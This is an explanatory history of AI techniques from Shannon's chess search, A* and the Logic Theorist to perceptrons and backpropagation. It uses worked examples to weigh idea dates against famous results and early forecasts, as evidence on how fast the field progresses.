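# Milestones in AI from heuristic search and decision trees to deep learning, and what they show about the pace of progress

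## What counts as a milestone, and the ideas needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks people do by thinking, such as choosing a chess move, reading handwriting or translating a sentence. The name dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the past 75 years, researchers have introduced many methods, and a few of them changed what computers could do: heuristic search, temporal-difference learning, decision trees, backpropagation, convolutional networks, variational autoencoders and transformers. The dates of these methods and the achievements that followed are among the few pieces of hard evidence on how fast the field advances.

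Any list of milestones, including one from 2026, depends on the year it was written, because it contains the methods that had succeeded by then. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) observes that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have stressed theorem proving, expert systems and heuristic search, one from the early 2000s would have stressed decision trees and other statistical methods, and one from the 2020s must put neural networks first. Schmidhuber helped to develop neural networks and concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but the observation is hard to dispute.

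### Three things with one name

People use the word "milestone" for at least three different things. One is a technique milestone, a new method dated by its first publication. Another is a result milestone, a demonstrated achievement such as beating the world chess champion, dated by the event itself. The two dates can be far apart. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how a machine could choose its moves but presented no working program, so it counts as a technique milestone and not a result milestone.

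The third sense comes from people who measure trends. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists 123 "milestone" systems and the amount of computation used to train each one. That amount doubled about every 21 months until 2010, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. In this sense, a system matters only as a data point for estimating the growth rate. The estimate for the early period is weakly supported because it rests on 19 systems spread over 58 years.

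Convolutional networks, a family of programs for recognising images, show why the distinction matters. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a layered network that recognised a shape wherever it appeared in the picture. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a close relative trained to read zip codes from the US mail. The celebrated result came in 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

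The breakthrough in convolutional networks can be dated to 1980 for the idea or to 2012 for the result, but confusing the two leads to errors. A forecaster who lists both the 1980 paper and the 2012 victory as new ideas has counted convolutional networks twice and will overestimate how quickly ideas arrive. A forecaster who looks only at techniques may wrongly conclude that little happened in computer vision in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues found that the number of calculations used in training grew faster from about 2010, with no noticeable jump as the field moved to large neural networks.

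A dataset's inclusion rules can determine what counts as a milestone. *AI Models*, the successor to the dataset of 2022, covers more than 3,500 systems and is maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. To be included, a system must have a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. These rules exclude purely theoretical proposals, however influential, and Shannon's chess player meets neither requirement. The database is also much fuller for recent years, with 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. Epoch AI describes the early coverage as "quite sparse", so the rising number of entries does not show that the number of ideas is rising.

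### Search trees

Many problems come down to a sequence of choices. A chess player picks a move, the opponent picks a reply, and each reply opens up new moves. In proving a theorem, each deduction makes further deductions possible. Draw the starting position as a point, with a line from it for every legal choice, then do the same at the end of each line, and the drawing is a search tree. The average number of choices at each point is the branching factor, *b*. If the depth, *d*, is the number of successive choices, then the number of different paths through the tree is *b* multiplied by itself *d* times:

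number of paths = *b*<sup>*d*</sup>

Shannon drew a small example in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes 3² = 9 final positions. One more move by each side would make 81. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. Shannon assumed a game of 40 moves a side and arrived at 10<sup>120</sup> variations. He estimated that a machine working through one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though the same assumptions actually give more than 10<sup>106</sup> years.

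This growth is usually called combinatorial explosion, and faster computers help surprisingly little. With a branching factor of 30, a machine a thousand times faster can look only about two choices further ahead in the same time, one for each player. Reducing the branching factor helps far more. Looking four choices ahead with 30 options at each point means 810,000 paths, but with six options it means 1,296. This is why heuristics are appealing. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that tells a search which options to try first or leave out, but it can be wrong and cause the search to miss the best move.

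### Learning from examples

A programmer can write such rules by hand or use machine learning to derive them from examples. In machine learning, the programmer chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure tunes them until the formula's outputs fit a collection of worked examples, called the training set. For a digit reader, each example is an image and the correct digit.

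Schmidhuber traces the idea to 1805, when Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and picks the weights that minimize the total squared error. Mathematically, this is the simplest kind of neural network.

Squared error is one example of a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. Training means reducing the loss, and the standard way to do it is gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy seems to have proposed first, in 1847. For every parameter, the procedure works out how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The procedure then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

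new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

A model with a single parameter, output = *w* × input, can be trained on a single example in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4, and the loss (the squared error) is 16. The slope of the loss is then 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16, so raising *w* reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes up by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and *w* approaches 3, the right value.

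Real models differ mainly in size. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, compare the loss to a hilly landscape in which the procedure keeps stepping downhill. They add that most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples and repeats this for many batches. Stepping downhill leads to a low point, though not necessarily to the lowest one.

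In modern AI the formula is usually an artificial neural network, which consists of many small units. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + constant)

One common choice for *f* leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without *f*, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than one layer, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Training them by gradient descent requires a way to find the slope of the loss for weights deep in the stack with a manageable amount of computation.

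A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new examples, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce its training examples and still fail on others. Practitioners call this overfitting. They therefore keep some examples, the test set, out of training and judge the model on those. Le Cun and colleagues trained their network, which had 2,578 independent parameters, on 9,840 digits and tested it on another 2,707. It got 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits wrong, so its error rate should be quoted as 3.4%.

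The paper's abstract gives a different figure, an error rate of 1%, which the network reached on handwritten digits by rejecting about 9% of them as too uncertain. The paper says that the group set the rejection thresholds by looking at performance on the test set. Choosing settings this way makes a result look somewhat better than it would on fresh data. To avoid this, researchers usually tune such settings on a third collection of data, the validation set. The ImageNet contest had roughly 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing.

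### Compute and benchmarks

Comparing a network from 1989 with one from 2026 requires a common measure. The usual one is compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train or run a system. A FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the amount of work it does.

The digit reader of 1989, for example, had 98,442 connections between neurons. Processing an image takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, and finding the gradient takes about four more. Thirty passes through 9,840 training images therefore required roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, which took a workstation about three days. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP,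 nearly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold every year since 2020.

Many of these numbers are estimates. When a developer does not publish the compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the hardware and the length of the run. Even its "confident" entries may be off by a factor of three either way, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Errors of that size hardly affect a trend that spans fifteen powers of ten, but they can make it hard to tell which of two models from the same year used more compute.

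Compute measures what goes into a system. To measure how well the system performs, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. One example is the ImageNet contest, in which models sort images into about a thousand categories. Its best-known score, the top-5 error rate, is the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. The 15.3% error rate of 2012 therefore means that the network's five guesses included the correct label for about 85% of images, not that its first guess was right that often.

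Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. By 2012 the best error rate on MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, was below 0.3%, which Krizhevsky and colleagues describe as approaching human performance. Once nearly every system passes a test, the scores no longer separate good methods from better ones, and flat scores may mean only that little improvement is still possible on that test.

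### The techniques and their dates

The table lists the seven techniques in order of first publication, with the year and task of the result that made each one famous.

| Technique | First publication | Famous result | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search | 1950 | 1997 | Beating the world chess champion |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1959 | 1992 | Playing backgammon close to the level of the best humans |
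| Decision trees | 1963 | 2015 | Winning prediction contests on tables of data |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | Learning useful internal representations from examples |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2012 | Naming the objects in photographs |
| Variational autoencoders | 2013 | 2022 | Generating pictures from written descriptions |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2022 | Holding a conversation, in ChatGPT |

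The years in both columns are less certain than they look. For backpropagation, Schmidhuber gives 1970 and credits Seppo Linnainmaa, while *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) gives 1974 and credits Paul Werbos. Many people know the method from a 1986 paper that Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote, but according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton has confirmed that many others invented it earlier. Depending on which of these years is used for the idea, the gap between idea and result is sixteen years, twelve, or zero. The date for convolutional networks is also uncertain, though less so, because Fukushima had already published preliminary reports in 1979. Temporal-difference learning is listed under 1959 because Arthur Samuel used the idea in a checkers program that year, although its name and general theory date from 1988.

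Choosing the years of the famous results involves even more judgement. Decision trees never had one famous public result, so 2015 marks a run of contest victories by programs that combine many trees. Several of the results also needed more than one technique. The backgammon program and the ImageNet winner were both neural networks that relied on backpropagation, and the picture generators of 2022 combined a variational autoencoder with other parts. The table also leaves out all the methods that looked promising but failed.

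People who use this record to judge the pace of AI want to know how quickly new ideas appear, how long they take to matter, and whether they first needed faster computers, more data, another idea, or only someone willing to try them at a larger scale.

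## Heuristic search and the first forecasts, 1950 to 1973

Heuristic search is the oldest of the seven techniques, and it led to the first confident forecasts about AI. Researchers developed most of its basic methods between 1950 and 1968, while working on problems in chess, logic and route-finding. Well before that work was finished, two of these researchers predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

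### Shannon's chess player

No machine can follow every variation of a chess game to the end, so Shannon proposed stopping after a few moves and scoring the resulting positions. His crude formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts for 200, more than everything else together, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. The value of a position is White's total minus Black's, so a high value is good for White.

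Choosing a move also means allowing for the opponent's reply. Shannon's rule, which programmers call minimax, assumes that White picks the move with the highest value and Black the move with the lowest. The calculation starts at the end of the search tree and works back to the present position. In Shannon's small tree of nine final positions, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first. One of the other moves might turn out better, but only if Black blunders.

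Shannon thought that a machine looking at every variation to the same depth would be slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a millionth of a second each. The scores would also be meaningless in the middle of an exchange, when one side is a queen ahead for a single move. By contrast, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked human masters to think aloud, the master in the case Shannon reports considered only 44 positions. Shannon therefore preferred a program that dropped unpromising moves early and followed checks and captures until the position settled down. Dropping moves early risks missing the strongest one, which sometimes seems to give away a piece.

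### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist, a program written by Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, applied search to logic. It looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms. The theorems in the book's second chapter concern the words "not", "or" and "if … then".

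A program that started from the axioms and deduced whatever it could would produce endless true statements, almost all of them irrelevant. The Logic Theorist instead started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, describe its three methods:

- **Substitution:** check whether the theorem is an axiom or a known theorem with other expressions in place of its variables.
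- **Detachment:** find a known statement of the form "if X, then the theorem", and try to prove X.
- **Chaining:** to prove "if *p*, then *r*", find a known statement "if *p*, then *q*", and try to prove "if *q*, then *r*". The program could also do this from the other end.

Detachment and chaining replace the original problem with a new one, called a subproblem, and each subproblem is a branch of the search tree. For example, theorem 2.55 is "if not *p*, then (if *p* or *q*, then *q*)". The program found an axiom that let it swap the two conditions. That left the subproblem "if *p* or *q*, then (if not *p*, then *q*)", which was already on its list as theorem 2.53, so the proof was complete.

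Newell and Simon first tested the Logic Theorist by hand, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students acting as parts of the program. A computer running it produced its first proof in August 1956 and went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. It also found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's for a later theorem, 2.85. Moews and Shrager have since repaired the code published in 1956 and run it, probably for the first time on any machine. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems, which makes the original figure of 38 credible.

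This is less impressive than it sounds. For each theorem, the program could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove, so most proofs needed only a step or two. The search trees were also very small. In the rerun of the 1956 code, the program stopped creating subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution, and a teaching version from 1963 needed only three subproblems to prove theorem 2.55.

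Newell, Shaw and Simon then studied how people solve such problems and built what they learned into a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver. Its main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. For someone in Pittsburgh who wants to be in London, for example, the difference is a distance of several thousand miles. A plane can reduce it, but the traveler must first get to the airport, so that becomes a new goal, which a taxi can achieve.

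The procedure contains nothing specific to planes or logic, so a programmer can apply it to another subject by supplying the possible actions and a table of the differences each one reduces. This generality made the General Problem Solver so attractive that, according to the National Academies Press's *Allen Newell*, it set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

### Alpha-beta pruning

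Heuristics that discard moves can discard the right one. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work of minimax without that risk because it skips only positions that cannot affect the choice of move. The tree in the table has the same shape as Shannon's, and its nine made-up scores give White's three moves the same values as in his example.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies, in order | Value for White |
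|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 4 | 1 |
| B | −7, 2, 5 | −7 |
| C | 0, −6, 8 | −6 |

1. The program scores all three replies to move A. Black would choose the reply worth 1, so White can be sure of at least 1.
2. It scores the first reply to move B and gets −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less after B. White already has something better, so the program skips the other two replies.
3. It scores the first reply to move C and gets 0. That is also less than 1, so it again skips the other two. The true value of C is −6, but White does not need to know that to reject it.

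The program has scored five positions instead of nine and still chosen A. Alpha is the value White can already be sure of, here 1. In deeper trees the program also keeps beta, the lowest value to which Black can already hold White, and uses it to skip White's moves in the same way.

How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, then tried C and then A, it would have had to score all nine positions, because each move would have been better than the last. Programs therefore use heuristics to guess which moves are best and try those first. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't change its result.

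Nobody seems to have thought much of alpha-beta at first. In a letter in SAILDART (1973), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, John McCarthy recalls proposing it at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop to someone who had written a chess program, who was not convinced. McCarthy, who named both AI and alpha-beta, did not realise that the simple version always gives the same answer as full minimax, which two colleagues, Edwards and Hart, discovered later.

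Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best possible saving, and Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search*, give their formula. For a branching factor *b* and an even depth *d*, a search in perfect order scores

2 × *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 positions, instead of *b*<sup>*d*</sup>.

With 35 moves at each point and a depth of 4, a program scores 1,500,625 final positions in a full search and 2,449 in a perfectly ordered one. The exponent halves because the program has to consider every move for one player but needs only one good reply from the other. With the same effort, the program can therefore search about twice as deep.

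Real programs come close to this. Plaat and colleagues cite chess programs that searched 1.2 to 2.2 times as many positions as the minimum calculated for them. In their own tests of chess, checkers and Othello programs, the first move tried was usually enough to cut a search short where that was possible.

Even with perfect pruning, the search still grows exponentially. Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> variations would fall to roughly 10<sup>60</sup>, which would take more than 10<sup>46</sup> years to search at a million a second.

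### Finding the shortest path with A*

Many search problems have no opponent, such as finding the shortest route for a driver or the sequence of actions that takes a robot the least time or energy. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) solved this kind of problem with an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). They worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where colleagues were building Shakey, a mobile robot that had to plan its own movements.

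A* keeps a list of points it has reached but not yet explored. For each point *n*, it calculates

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h* is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program repeatedly takes the point with the lowest *f* off the list and adds that point's neighbours. It stops when the point it takes off is the destination.

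The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible on a road map, since no road can be shorter than a straight line. Hart and colleagues called an algorithm "admissible" if it is guaranteed to find a shortest path, and they proved that A* is admissible in this sense whenever *h* never overestimates.

Suppose a driver wants to go from S to G. The roads are S–A (4 km), S–B (3 km), S–D (5 km), A–G (8 km), B–C (4 km) and C–G (3 km). The straight-line distances to G are 5 km from A, 7 km from B, 3 km from C and 12 km from D.

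| Step | Point taken off the list | What is then on the list, with *g* + *h* = *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 4 + 5 = 9; B: 3 + 7 = 10; D: 5 + 12 = 17 |
| 2 | A | B: 10; G: 12 + 0 = 12; D: 17 |
| 3 | B | C: 7 + 3 = 10; G: 12; D: 17 |
| 4 | C | G: 10 + 0 = 10; D: 17 |
| 5 | G | Finished: S–B–C–G, 10 km |

In step 2 the program finds a 12 km route to G, but it keeps searching because B has a lower *f* and might lead to a shorter route. It then finds the 10 km route through B without exploring D, which lies in the wrong direction. With *h* set to zero everywhere, it would have explored D as well.

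The program is guaranteed to find the shortest route because it always takes the point with the lowest *f* first. Until it finishes, the list always contains a point on the shortest route with the correct *g*. Since *h* does not overestimate, that point's *f* is at most 10 km. A longer route that has reached G has an *f* equal to its full length, which is more than 10 km, so the program cannot accept it. The guarantee no longer holds if *h* overestimates. If the estimate for B had been 10 km, B's *f* would have been 13 km, and the program would have returned the 12 km route.

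Hart and colleagues also proved that, under one further assumption about the estimate, no algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee can explore fewer points than A*. But on a large problem with a poor estimate, A* still runs into the same combinatorial explosion as any other search.

Game developers still use A* and its descendants to move characters around obstacles, and engineers use them to plan routes for robots and vehicles. One descendant, D*, repairs a route when a robot meets an obstacle that was not on its map. Another, Hybrid A*, accounts for how sharply a car can turn.

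### The forecasts of 1958 and 1965

Optimism came early. Shannon's 1950 paper listed machines that could translate languages, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions as possible developments "in the immediate future". The best-known forecasts are those of Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a speech that Simon gave at a banquet in November 1957. They predicted that within ten years:

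1. a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

They went further in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They expected that in a "visible future" the problems computers could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1965 Simon similarly wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

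None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by 1968. The best chess programs were then well below master level, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* on AGIRecord, an online record of AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, almost forty years after the speech.

The theorem is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems are important. A reasonable candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. People had posed the problem, so the program supplied only the proof. AI systems have since proved theorems whose importance nobody disputes.

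The forecast about music has no clear date of fulfilment either. A computer had already composed a string quartet by the time of the speech, but critical acclaim did not follow within ten years. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, which is evidence of at least skilful imitation.

The psychology forecast was partly right about the direction. By the early 1970s, psychologists were using information-processing models that drew a good deal on AI, but programs never became the normal form of a psychological theory.

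The deadline for Simon's 1965 prediction was 1985, when computers could do only a small part of human work. In 2026 they can do far more of it, but still not all.

### Why small successes misled

Newell and Simon had programs that solved real problems, and they used heuristics because they knew about combinatorial explosion. They mistakenly assumed that heuristics that worked on small search trees would keep working on large ones.

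A made-up example shows how little a small success proves. Suppose a program has ten options at each step, and a good heuristic narrows them to three, keeping the right option 95% of the time.

| Steps in the solution | Paths with all ten options | Paths with three options | Chance that the right path survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 86% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 59,049 | 60% |
| 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.5 billion | 36% |

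The heuristic seems to solve the whole problem for a three-step proof, but for a twenty-step proof the program still has billions of paths to search, even with the heuristic, and will probably miss the answer. The Logic Theorist's proofs were short ones that belong in the top row of the table, so they could not show how well the method would work on longer proofs.

The forecast was based on Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who had read about the program and laughed at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

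The goals were still possible under the same arithmetic, but steady progress required either computers that kept getting faster by a constant factor or better ways to prune the search. Both arrived, and computers eventually beat the best human chess players, though much later than forecast.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the replies

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked the inference in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for RAND, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that early success on easy problems need not be a first step towards solving hard ones, just as a man who climbs a tree gets closer to the moon without making progress towards reaching it.

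Dreyfus also thought progress would stall because people's sense of what matters could not be reduced to explicit rules. A chess master, for example, notices that some part of the board looks important and begins to calculate only there, without counting through thousands of possibilities. In the same way, a listener picks the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence without going through the others. A program that followed explicit rules would lack this sense and have to search through everything, and he expected there to be too many possibilities for it to handle.

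De Groot's master, with 44 positions, fits this description of human play well. But a machine does not have to play the same way, and Deep Blue later won by examining vastly more positions than any human could. Dreyfus had written scornfully about the chess programs of the time, and researchers at MIT answered him in 1967, when their program Mac Hack beat him. The loss was embarrassing, but one game against an amateur was little evidence of whether success on easy problems would carry over to hard ones.

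The criticism with the greatest practical effect came from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey, based on two months of reading and discussion, along with comments from researchers. Lighthill saw some respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots", and doubted that there were good reasons to fund it. His central argument was that combinatorial explosion soon made general methods too slow, and that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject.

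McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving itself, whether people or machines did it. He also objected to Lighthill's treatment of combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment. Researchers had known about it "from the beginning", and a heuristic was by definition a way to reduce it. Finding ways to represent the detailed knowledge that programs needed was one of the main problems AI researchers were working on.

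This is a good defence of the research but a weaker one of the forecasts, which McCarthy did not try to defend. He conceded that some people had been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems, and he blamed the published predictions on a belief that any problem-solving ability could be fitted into a scheme like the General Problem Solver's. He wrote that its inventors were mistaken and asked the inventors of future schemes to express their hopes more cautiously.

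Lighthill complained that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied that he would lose a £250 bet if they did no better by 1978, and he lost it that year when the Scottish master David Levy beat the strongest program. McCarthy also thought master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise general patterns on the board, but he underestimated what faster search could do.

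Lighthill's report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade, and Britain did not attempt another major national programme until 1982. According to the *Lighthill report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Lighthill also predicted that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between. But researchers were still building robots in 1998, when the 25 years ended.

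## From the perceptron to backpropagation, 1957 to 1989

While Newell and Simon were writing heuristics by hand, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was working on a machine that would learn its own rules. He began the project in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with money from the US Navy, and called the machine a perceptron. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented it as a simplified model of the brain. Sensory units react to light and send signals through random connections to association units, which fire if their total input reaches a threshold. The association units send signals to response units, which give the answer.

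The best-known version learns only from its mistakes. As Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, describes it, the connections into the association units stay fixed and training changes only the weights between them and the response unit. If the output is 1 or 0, the rule is

new *w* = old *w* + step size × (right answer − output) × input

When the perceptron's answer is correct, its weights stay the same. A perceptron with two inputs can learn "or", for example, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. It outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *c* is above zero, where the constant *c* acts as the weight of an input that is always 1. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c* start at zero and the step size is 1, the perceptron can learn "or" in four corrections.

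| Inputs | Right answer | Output | *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c* after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the perceptron's learning rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, as long as each example keeps recurring.

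### What people said about it

The laboratory built a perceptron, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors. It learned to identify all 26 letters in a fixed position, which was about the limit of its capacity. With two typefaces at once, it identified at most about 85% of letters correctly. On tasks this hard, it was likely to fail to recognise a letter that had been moved.

The publicity went much further. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the *New York Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged it. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's bulletin the imminent birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to Popular Science's *A forecast on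 artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also thought an assembly line could produce brains that were conscious of their own existence.

He was far more sober in his 1961 book. He wrote that perceptrons of this kind might need to be excessively large, could take too long to learn and generalised poorly. For example, a perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its field of view would have to learn again for the lower half.

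### Exclusive-or and the theorems of 1969

Some tasks have no suitable weights. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each of the four possible input pairs puts a condition on the weights.

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | *c* ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *c* > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *c* > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0 |

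Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0, while adding the first and last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* ≤ 0. These cannot both be true. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives an example. This "hidden" unit adds up the two inputs and fires if the sum is above 1.5, which happens only when both are on. The output unit also adds up the inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is firing, and fires if the result is above 0.5.

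Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptrons have fixed detectors, each of which receives some of the inputs, and an output unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. As the online course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* explains, they proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of *n* inputs only if at least one detector receives all *n*. This was a serious blow because the appeal of perceptrons was that they combined many small, local observations. Minsky and Papert also proved that detectors limited to a fixed number of points cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece.

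The theorems apply to networks with a single trained layer, but many readers concluded that neural networks in general could not do such things. Rumelhart and colleagues note that Minsky and Papert themselves pointed out that enough hidden units can produce any mapping from inputs to outputs. But nobody had a dependable rule for training networks with hidden units. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. The judgement was wrong, but O'Toole's description is harsh, since Minsky and Papert presented it as a guess.

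Rosenblatt had already tried to train the hidden layer, with a method he called "back-propagating error correction". His units were all-or-nothing, so a small change to a weight usually had no effect on the output and didn't show whether the weight should go up or down. He had also proved that a rule without randomness could fail, because two hidden units that start with identical weights may receive identical corrections forever. His method therefore relied partly on chance to select which hidden units to correct. It helped in some small simulations, but learning became unstable if the hidden layer changed too quickly.

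Money for neural networks became scarcer after 1969, though how much the book contributed is disputed. Papert's *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert) retells the popular account as a parody of Snow White, in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill one of two sisters so that the other can keep the Defense Department's research funds. Research never stopped altogether. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari had published a way of training multilayer networks by gradient descent in 1967, and in Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko described a network with the equivalent of eight layers in 1971, trained by a different method.

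### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly with their input. A common choice in the 1980s was the logistic function, *f*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the unit's sum *s* increases. Its slope is easy to calculate because it equals output × (1 − output).

A change to a weight deep in a network changes one unit's sum, which changes that unit's output, which changes the sums in the next layer, and so on up to the loss. According to the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is the product of the slopes of these steps. If a unit feeds several others, the slopes along the different routes add up.

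Different weights share most of these links, so working out each chain separately would repeat a lot of work. Backpropagation starts at the output and finds the slope of the loss with respect to each output unit's sum. It then uses those slopes to find the slopes for the layer below, and continues down to the first layer. The backward pass takes about as much work as the forward pass that produced the output. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would have taken 2,578 extra runs per image for the 1989 digit reader.

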